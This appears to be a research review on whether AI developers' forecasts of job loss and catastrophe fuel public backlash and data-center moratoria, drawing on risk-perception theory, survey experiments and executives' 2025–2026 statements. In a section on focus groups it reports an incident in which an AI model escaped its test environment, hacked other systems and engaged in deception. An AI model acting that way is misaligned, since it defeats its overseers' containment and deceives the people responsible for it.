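# How AI developers' forecasts of radical change affect public backlash and regulation

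## The question and what research on risk perception predicts

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have given the public very different accounts of what their technology will do. Some of their leaders have warned of mass unemployment and even human extinction. Others have described AI as an ordinary tool whose effects will come gradually, and some leaders have done both. In the United States, these descriptions became a political issue in 2026, as public opposition to AI grew and some governments halted construction of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI systems.

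People disagree about whether candor made that opposition worse. A candid forecast is a developer's public statement of the large changes it expects from its technology, including harms. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, and modest framing presents a technology as gradual, ordinary or low in risk. Backlash is organised or measurable public opposition, as distinct from private worry. A moratorium is a temporary halt on an activity, by law or by voluntary agreement. If candid forecasts cause more backlash and more moratoria than modest framing does, developers have a reason to stop telling the public what they expect.

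Many people in Washington blame AI developers for the public backlash against them. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House advisers see the industry's leaders as a political liability, largely because they keep talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in November that Silicon Valley's pitch for AI had missed the mark, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026).

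Other writers think the pitch is irrelevant because people are reacting to real harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, mocks executives for thinking that cheerful messaging will end the anger. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, name the data center backlash as the new "existential threat" to AI. Neighbors can dislike a data center without having heard any forecast.

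Much of the public may also not believe the developers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI present a slowdown as a matter of safety when the real reason could be their finances, since both companies spend investors' money very fast.

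If developers' forecasts frightened people into opposing AI, softer language should calm them. If people object to costs they can see, softer language will do little, and they will also discount it if they think developers say whatever suits their business. Politicians mix the two kinds of objection. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Curi that AI threatens jobs and that his party should campaign on the industry's political money and on data centers. Developers' forecasts might have contributed to the worry about jobs, but the political money and the data centers would exist without those forecasts.

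### Five features of a forecast and four kinds of message

Statements described as "alarming" or "hype" can differ in several ways. One is the size of the predicted change. Another is whether the change would be good or bad for the listener, since a promise to cure most diseases is as large a forecast as a warning of mass unemployment. Timing also varies, and people may treat a harm due in two years differently from one due in thirty. A speaker who says "our product will eliminate jobs" identifies who is responsible, while one who says "AI will eliminate jobs" does not. Finally, the speaker may or may not offer a remedy, such as retraining or a new law.

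Critics of the developers often object to one of these features while appearing to object to another. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained to Curi that Altman and other chief executives want the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits, and said that nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. He is objecting to who decides, so a forecast of less radical change from the same billionaires would not answer him.

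The features help to separate four kinds of message. Suppose a company sells an AI system that keeps accounts for businesses. It could describe the system in any of these ways (the sentences are invented):

| Kind of message | What the developer tells the public | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candid forecast | The large changes it expects, including harms | "Within five years our system will do most of the work of junior accountants, and many of them will lose their jobs." |
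| Utopian promise | Radical change, benefits only | "Within five years our system will end the drudgery of accounting and make every small business richer." |
| Modest framing | Gradual, ordinary or low-risk change | "Our system is a better spreadsheet, and accountants' work will change slowly, as it always has." |
| Silence | Nothing about wider effects | "Our system reads scanned invoices in forty languages and costs $30 a month." |

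The candid forecast and the utopian promise here describe change of the same size and timing but differ in whether it is good or bad. The candid forecast and the modest framing differ in all three features, so a researcher who compares only those two can't tell which feature affected the audience's reaction. Forecasts of the same kind can also have different features. If the company added "and we will pay for their retraining", its forecast would still be candid, but it would also include a remedy, and people could hold the company to it.

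Modest framing is honest when the developer expects little change, and a developer who predicts catastrophe without believing it is being dishonest. Audiences can't see what a developer believes, so Serazio's suspicion is hard to dispel.

### Dread, amplification, trust and outrage

Research on how people judge risk is much older than the AI dispute, and most of it comes from studies of nuclear power, chemicals and food. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as newness and controllability. Because the ratings tended to be correlated, factor analysis could reduce most of them to two underlying factors, dread and unknown risk. Dread is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly shared. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood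 by science and slow to show their harm. Dread mattered more for policy, because people wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored higher on it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) likewise write that people call for stricter regulation of high-dread risks than of low-dread risks with the same death toll.

These findings suggest that a candid forecast would raise opposition. Extinction has nearly every feature of dread. Job loss isn't fatal, but it has several of those features because it is involuntary, out of the worker's control and unfairly shared. Calling the product "a better spreadsheet" should reduce opposition because it ties something new to something familiar. But the studies compare different hazards, such as nuclear reactors and bicycles. They don't show that one executive's sentence can move a technology from one end of the scale to the other.

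*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) suggests how a sentence might acquire that much force. It tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, yet it brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. The paper uses ideas from communications theory to describe how information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station drops part of the message, strengthens another part, attaches values to it and sends it on. The public's response then has further effects, including new regulation and distrust of other technologies, and people respond to those in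 turn. This whole process is called social amplification of risk, but it can also weaken the public's response, as with smoking and indoor radon, which drew relatively little public interest for the harm they did.

Four properties of information about a risk help determine whether it raises or lowers public concern: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what images it evokes. A famous executive's forecast of disaster is dramatic and widely repeated from the start. A later correction may not undo the effect, since, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Kasperson and colleagues also expected open disagreement among experts to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Lawmakers told Curi that AI executives themselves alternate between predicting prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single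 appearance. This inconsistency may therefore cause some of the damage that critics blame on candor.

Modest framing can also backfire through the same process. Kasperson and colleagues list events that carry a message beyond their literal content, and one is an official statement that a contaminant in the water poses very low risk compared with other risks. The public may take this to mean that the managers don't care about the people who will be harmed. An industry's press release also initially has less credibility than an independent scientist's report. The framework can therefore account for a backlash after either a warning or a reassurance, which makes it more useful for describing a controversy than for predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this and called the framework "fledgling".

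Research on trust gives a clearer reason to be wary of reassurance. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, after finding that bad news about nuclear power lowered people's reported trust far more than good news raised it. A developer that calls its product harmless and then has to explain an accident or a wave of layoffs loses trust that years of good conduct may not restore. A developer that gave warning stands to lose less trust when the harm arrives, but it risks predicting a disaster that never comes.

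Developers who stay silent run the same risk. Curi reported that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. The company had issued general warnings for years, but these evidently did not protect it from suspicion over the delay.

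Later studies found that this asymmetry depends partly on people's existing views. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But much of the difference came from people who already had a firm view and interpreted each event to fit it. Bad news clearly had more effect in its own right only among people with intermediate attitudes. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also reports evidence, from two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, that people's initial trust matters as well as the type of news. For AI, this means that a firm opponent will take a candid forecast as a confession or a sales trick, a firm supporter will take it as a sign of responsibility, and the forecast could change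 the views of only the undecided.

Peter Sandman, a consultant who advised companies and agencies on dealing with angry communities, summarized the practical side of this research as "risk equals hazard plus outrage." Hazard is what experts measure, such as expected deaths per year. Outrage is everything else that upsets people. *Responding to Community Outrage* (Sandman 1993) gives a correlation of about 0.2 between how many people a risk kills and how much it upsets people, so one ranking accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in the other. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman 1991) lists the components of outrage, which include whether a risk is coerced, controlled by others, unfair or exotic, whether its sources are trustworthy, and whether the people in charge respond to complaints. Several of these overlap with dread, and Sandman describes himself as a popularizer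 of other people's research, so his agreement with the earlier findings does not independently confirm them.

If hazard and outrage are nearly unrelated, as Sandman argues, public anger should depend less on how much change developers forecast than on the terms they offer. "Our system will replace you, and we are building it anyway" is coercive and unfair at any scale. The same forecast should anger people less if it comes with a say in the decision and a remedy. Sandman also calls misleading the public a losing strategy, which counts against false reassurance. But he wrote for officials facing public outrage over a small hazard, and he warned that his book would be of almost no use for the opposite problem, a serious hazard that people ignore. If the developers' forecasts are right, AI is at least partly that opposite problem.

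These bodies of research disagree most sharply about the effect of a candid forecast. Research on dread and amplification suggests that it will increase opposition, while research on trust and outrage suggests that it may reduce opposition, at least compared with a reassurance that later proves false. Researchers have tested a similar trade-off with candid health messages. Both predictions could be right at different times, since candor could increase opposition at once and reassurance could increase it after something goes wrong. There is also disagreement about how easily a warning works. Weinberg thought scaring people was the easy part, whereas Sandman thought that most people are apathetic about most risks and very hard to alarm.

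### From a statement to a moratorium

Even a forecast that alarms people does not lead directly to a law. News media have to cover the developer's statement, and people have to believe it, worry about it, and come to prefer some policy because of that worry. Enough of them then have to act on that preference, by voting or attending a hearing, and lawmakers have to respond. If each of these six steps halved the effect, one sixty-fourth of it would remain, and if any step failed completely, the forecast would have no effect on the law through this process.

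Several links between warnings about AI and political pressure looked weak in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) examined why prominent warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public. The warnings got plenty of coverage, yet online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but other surveys found that the public thought catastrophe unlikely. Most people favoured strong regulation. However, when the same research group surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and a preference that ranks so low seldom decides how people vote.

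Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they had an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in finding that warnings of extinction don't. The test doesn't isolate the effect of a risk's size, because job loss is smaller, nearer and easier to imagine than extinction. Still, the result suggests that a developer's forecast of unemployment is more likely to contribute to a backlash than its forecast of human extinction.

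The last link can fail even when the others hold. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington in September 2026. Forecasts can also reach lawmakers directly, without first changing voters' minds, and an opinion poll would miss that route. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described members of Congress reacting that same month to Anthropic insiders who had warned that AI could end humanity.

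### What would count as evidence

No single study could trace a forecast's effects all the way to a moratorium, so several kinds of evidence are needed. A survey experiment, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups, can test whether a forecast changes beliefs, worry and policy preferences, but not whether it would lead anyone to attend a hearing. Records of disputes provide evidence on the later steps, including what opponents said, when they organised, and what lawmakers cited when they voted. Researchers can also compare counties. A national executive's forecast reaches every county at about the same time, so if forecasts alone drove moratoria, support for a moratorium should be as strong in counties with no data center planned nearby as in counties with one. Older technologies can be studied from the first promise to the final rule, but they differ from AI in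 many ways.

Three confounders, meaning other causes that could produce the same pattern, affect all the non-experimental evidence. Accidents are the most obvious. An incident can both frighten the public and prompt a developer to issue a warning, which then seems to have caused the fear. Local costs are another, since residents who object to noise or electricity prices may cite an executive's forecast because it makes a good argument. Prior distrust is the hardest to control for. It makes people more likely to oppose a project and also changes how they interpret any statement about it, as Poortinga and Pidgeon found with genetically modified food.

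Public backlash can also change how developers talk about AI. Regulators told Curi that they wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI were using late-Friday announcements and weekend blog posts to quietly correct damaging narratives before selling shares to the public. If developers soften their language because the public is already angry, modest framing will coincide with strong backlash without having caused it. A simple comparison of tone and opposition will then make candor look safer than it is.

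## Survey experiments that vary what people are told about AI's impact

Survey experiments assign texts at random, so companies' tendency to adjust their tone to the public mood can't distort the results. But the results of two large experiments on AI and jobs seem to conflict on even the first steps by which a forecast might lead to a moratorium. One found that forecasts of job loss did not change which policies Americans wanted, while the other found that a pessimistic speech increased demand for government intervention.

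### Changing the date of the forecast

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 to test whether people react more strongly to a closer threat. Three groups read that "transformative AI", meaning AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, would cause job losses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a fourth group read no forecast. Each text described experts who thought machine learning and robotics could replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced. Respondents then guessed when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry, and gave their opinions of several policies.

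The closer dates generally had no effect on worry about job loss, and they had no effect on support for retraining, a universal basic income, or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, worried more about technological unemployment than the group that read nothing, but their policy preferences were no different. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry by itself. The university's summary says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but the paper's abstract reports no such general effect.

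The researchers suggest that readers found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though the study did not test this. If they are right, an executive who predicts mass job losses within two years may worry people less than one who predicts them in a generation.

A study of this size could also easily miss a modest effect, such as a forecast raising support for limits on automation from 50% to 53%. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and on a yes-or-no question the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of more than five percentage points.

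It is still surprising that the forecasts raised worry without changing policy preferences, because worried people generally want more restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This correlation could arise because people who distrust large companies both worry about AI and want to restrict it, in which case a little more worry would not add much support for restrictions. The forecasts may also have raised worry by too little to matter.

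Workers may also have better evidence about their own jobs than a survey's paragraph about experts gives them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI ten more hours per week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average. Hartley and colleagues infer that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do their tasks, but their data can't rule out that workers with the most replaceable tasks simply use AI more. Under either explanation, some fear of job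 loss comes from workers' own jobs, and developers could not remove it by changing how they talk.

### Changing whether the news is good or bad

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most of them read a short speech about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. There were three speeches:

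- The optimistic speech forecast higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic speech forecast fewer jobs, lower wages and gains concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to do both things.

To continue, respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of those who had read no speech said yes. The table shows how each speech changed the answers compared with that group, in percentage points (a rise from 64% to 70.7% is 6.7 points).

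| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not statistically significant) |

The pessimistic speech had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one on demand for intervention. The optimistic speech's effect is also less certain, because it is statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.033) but not without those adjustments (p = 0.095). The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, an increase that could be due to chance.

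In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the other two speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. This is closer to the opposite of what Poortinga and Pidgeon's work on genetically modified food suggested, which was that people with firm views would interpret a forecast to fit them. But in 2024 people probably held their views about the future of work less firmly than people held their views about genetically modified food after years of public argument. If opinions about AI have hardened since then, speeches like these would now have less effect.

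The apparent difference from Menon and Zhang's result may arise because the two studies varied different things. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, every forecast was of job losses, and only the date varied. Battiston and colleagues varied both whether the change would be good or bad and what the politician promised to do about it. Some people who read the pessimistic speech may have wanted intervention because the politician offered to protect workers. The mention of tycoons could also have contributed. The 6.7 points therefore measure the combined effect of a forecast, a culprit and a remedy, whereas a developer's warning often contains only the forecast.

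The studies also asked different questions, but they got similar answers where the questions were similar. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies. When Battiston and colleagues did so too, the pessimistic speech had little effect of its own. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. The clearest difference was over taxing firms that use robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech supported more than readers of the optimistic one. So a gloomy forecast can persuade people that politicians should act without persuading them to support any particular law, such as a moratorium.

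### Willingness to act

Battiston and colleagues also tried to measure whether people would act on their opinions. They created three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and asked respondents whether they would sign one. Among people who had read no speech, 45% were willing. The pessimistic speech did not significantly change that figure, even though it had the largest effect on demand for intervention. The other two speeches each lowered it by about three percentage points. The optimistic speech mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech made them less willing to sign the optimistic one.

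The balanced speech is the closest of the three to a candid forecast because it describes both large benefits and large harms, although it is less certain than most executives' predictions. It made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to campaign for anything. If developers' forecasts have the same effect, candor could increase demand for regulation while slightly weakening backlash, in the sense of organised opposition.

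Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did. The link to the petition came at the end of the survey, after further questions, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of the 320 who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so the experiment shows each speech's effect on people's stated intention to sign, but not its effect on actual signing.

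The pessimistic speech had a larger effect on some groups, raising willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. The analysis covered more than a dozen subgroups, so a few such results could arise by chance. But a moratorium in one county needs only a small number of committed people, so the speech could matter politically even with an average effect close to zero.

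The effect on opinions also faded within about two months. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again, those who had read different speeches no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any specific policy. A single speech is easy to forget, especially since Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed between the two surveys.

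*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, describes the same gap between opinion and action in American politics. It uses "backlash" only for negative sentiment that comes with concrete demands for punitive policies, and argues that the United States was not yet close to that point, partly because AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important. National rankings are a poor guide to local disputes, however, because residents can care a great deal about one building even when AI ranks low nationally.

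### Environmental claims, older frames and catastrophe

Developers make claims about energy as well as job loss. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about energy, which are more relevant to the disputes over data centers. They divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy and help cut emissions, two read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, and one read nothing. In each pair, one group read a message from a scientist and the other read one from a journalist.

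The messages strongly changed what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised the average belief by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Opinions about regulation moved much less. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs. The positive message lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point increase was barely significant, and only because Brodeur and colleagues tested for an effect in the predicted direction alone. It would have fallen slightly outside the usual threshold if they had tested for effects in both directions.

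People who read about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, while the positive message produced no comparable optimism. The comparison is uneven because the positive message concentrated on energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one discussed AI more broadly. Still, the result fits Slovic's finding that bad news about nuclear power affected trust more than good news did. If a developer publishes one encouraging fact for every discouraging one, the encouraging facts may not offset the others.

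An earlier experiment suggests that such effects predate ChatGPT-era arguments about jobs. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed people in a nationally representative sample a description of AI as either "social progress" or a "Pandora's box". Those who read about social progress were more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed how people responded to the text. The reported difference is between the two descriptions, so it is unclear whether the hopeful one raised support or the frightening one lowered it. Developers could increase support just by dropping the frightening description, but only in the second case.

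Warnings of catastrophe can also raise fear of it without making it people's main concern. The University of Zurich described an experiment in which some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. The experiment had over 10,000 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but respondents remained much more worried about present problems, including job losses. The result fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction did worst. It also counts against Lennard's complaint that talk of apocalypse distracts people from existing harms, at least as a claim about public worry.

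### Does it matter who is speaking?

Serazio's suspicion that a warning of extinction is also a sales pitch applies only when the speaker has a product to sell. The experiments provide little evidence about such speakers. Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between messages delivered by a scientist and by a journalist, but neither sells AI. Battiston and colleagues used a fictional politician, and Menon and Zhang referred to unnamed experts.

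The closest thing to a test of warnings from real AI executives comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, where liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

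For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of this, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as implausible fearmongering. Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable. But the second script also differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the claim that AI is dehumanising replaced the claim that it makes people dumber. The groups were also small, participants were not randomly assigned to different speakers, and the aim was to find a message that would build support for safety rules. The sessions suggest that citing an accident is more persuasive than citing executives, but a randomised experiment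 would have to confirm this.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, developers could stop predicting disaster and still face much the same demand for regulation. Engagious also tested an anti-regulation script that promised rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy, and many participants did not believe it.

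A larger survey found similar distrust of reassurance. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 2,716 Americans in March 2026 how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. 26% trusted the statement and 67% distrusted it. More people trusted a promise that AI would create economic productivity that benefits everyone (36%), but 56% still distrusted it.

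These figures count against modest framing, since most people will not believe an executive who says that jobs are safe. They don't show that people would trust a candid forecast more. The published results include no matching question about leaders who predict widespread job losses from AI, and respondents might distrust those leaders too. Some people may also have rejected the reassurance because they already expected job losses, regardless of who was speaking. The question also combined government and industry, so the answers don't show how much of the distrust is directed at developers.

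### A party's message tests

In surveys between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research also tested how much each of more than 1,000 short videos increased support for the Democratic Party. It found that populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. Its example script begins with a forecast more extreme than most executives' warnings: "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." The script then accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It promises that corporations and billionaires will pay for a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed healthcare and protection from losing one's home.

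The frightening forecast may have helped win votes, but the script also contains an enemy and a generous remedy, and Blue Rose did not publish a comparison with the same script minus the 75% figure. Voters may have liked the guaranteed job. The speaker is also a political campaign criticising the companies, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a company makes the forecast itself. Nor does the test measure support for a moratorium. It measures support for a party, and the script's plan is to tax and compensate rather than to stop anything.

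*Polling as Propaganda*, published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses Blue Rose's polling as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF objects that several questions forced a choice between helping workers and enriching companies, when new technology might do both, and that the polling used loaded language about a "rigged" economy. It also says that the 75% figure has no credible basis in mainstream economic research, and that testing how well the figure moves voters amounts to "optimizing disinformation".

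The objection to the 75% figure is fair, and it limits what the video tests can show about honest forecasts. Blue Rose's own numbers also give some support to the complaint about wording. In one survey, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason, which includes AI. Mentioning AI evidently made some people more anxious. The trust questions are harder to dismiss because they offered four levels of trust and distrust instead of a forced choice between policies, and the published question about a rigged economy came from a separate survey three months earlier. The net figure of −41 would also still be negative after allowing for a fair amount of slanted wording.

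### What the experiments leave untested

None of the completed experiments directly compares a candid forecast with modest framing. The alternative to a warning was usually no message or a promise of large benefits, and no group read that AI is an ordinary tool whose effects will arrive slowly. Menon and Zhang's 2060 forecast comes closest, because it puts the change far away, and it was the forecast that raised worry most clearly. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, could help fill this gap. Under the plan, 1,500 people would watch a video on how technology replaces workers, one on how it makes them more productive, or an unrelated one, and then answer questions about AI regulation. The registry entry has no results yet, and the videos teach economics without quoting any developer.

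Each experiment also measured the effect of one exposure, whereas the public hears forecasts repeatedly and from many people, so the real effect could be larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, because Battiston and colleagues made people read carefully and pass a quiz, which executives can't require of the public. People in the comparison groups who read nothing during the survey had often heard warnings about AI before it, so the experiments estimate the effect of one more warning. If earlier warnings had already frightened most of the people who could be frightened, one more would do little, and a result near zero would be consistent with a large effect over several years.

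Menon and Zhang did their fieldwork in March 2024, Battiston and colleagues in late 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues in 2025, all before the backlash of 2026. Respondents in 2024 were judging a fairly abstract prospect, while many Americans now know of a proposed data center or of a layoff that an employer has blamed on AI. A forecast might now influence people more because they can connect it to something nearby, or less because they have already made up their minds.

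Hardly any of these studies measure support for moratoria. Bingaman and colleagues asked about banning AI, a more drastic step than pausing data center permits. Surveys from 2026 cover data centers but don't vary what people hear about AI's future. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* randomly varied the investments a company might offer the public. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* compared a data center that came with AI safety rules with one that did not. Caltech researchers polled people on moratoria and their main concern about data centers. In a direct test, researchers would show some residents a real executive's forecast of job losses, show others the same executive calling AI an ordinary tool, and then ask both groups whether their county should stop issuing data center permits.

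## Developers' job-loss warnings and their later retreat

Nobody has run that test, but statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 came fairly close to it. Both warned that AI would eliminate many jobs, and both later softened their warnings. If the warnings were turning people against AI, public concern should have risen after them, and it might have fallen again once they were softened.

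### What Amodei and Altman said

On May 28, 2025, VandeHei and Allen published an interview in which Dario Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is the reporters' paraphrase, and the word "bloodbath", which later coverage attached to the forecast, is also theirs. Amodei justified the warning by saying that AI developers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." The interview also covered benefits, such as a cure for cancer and economic growth of 10% a year. As a remedy, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model.

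Later reports often made the forecast sound more extreme. Two months afterwards, Fortune (2025) wrote that Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) and *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated the larger claim a year later. Kasperson and colleagues' work on amplification gives reason to expect such changes. Amodei has complained that social media clips make the warnings sound gloomier than they were.

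The warnings continued for about a year. In September 2025, Amodei told a conference in Washington that job losses were likely enough that Anthropic "felt there was a need to warn the world about it", according to Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*. In a long essay in January 2026, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. That spring, he told Fox News that "we may indeed have a serious employment crisis on our hands", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*.

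Sam Altman's forecasts were milder. At an event that MIT Sloan wrote up, he said "there will be classes of jobs that totally go away" but added that AI would also create new ones. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman was still warning about the near future, although he had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

In April 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports the accusation right after describing Amodei's employment warning and Anthropic's decision to give a powerful new model to only a few partners. Altman may have been referring to either or both.

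Amodei's tone changed a few weeks later. On May 5, beside the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this remaining work expands to fill people's time, making them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that Amodei qualified this almost at once, saying AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

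Altman went further in Sydney on May 26, saying AI would probably not cause "the kind of jobs apocalypse that some of the companies in our space advocate" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", but said the risk "still may" materialise.

Anthropic's retreat was brief. In the same week as Altman's remarks, its co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace human labor "at very large scale" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In June, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), and proposed a universal basic income if such loss occurred.

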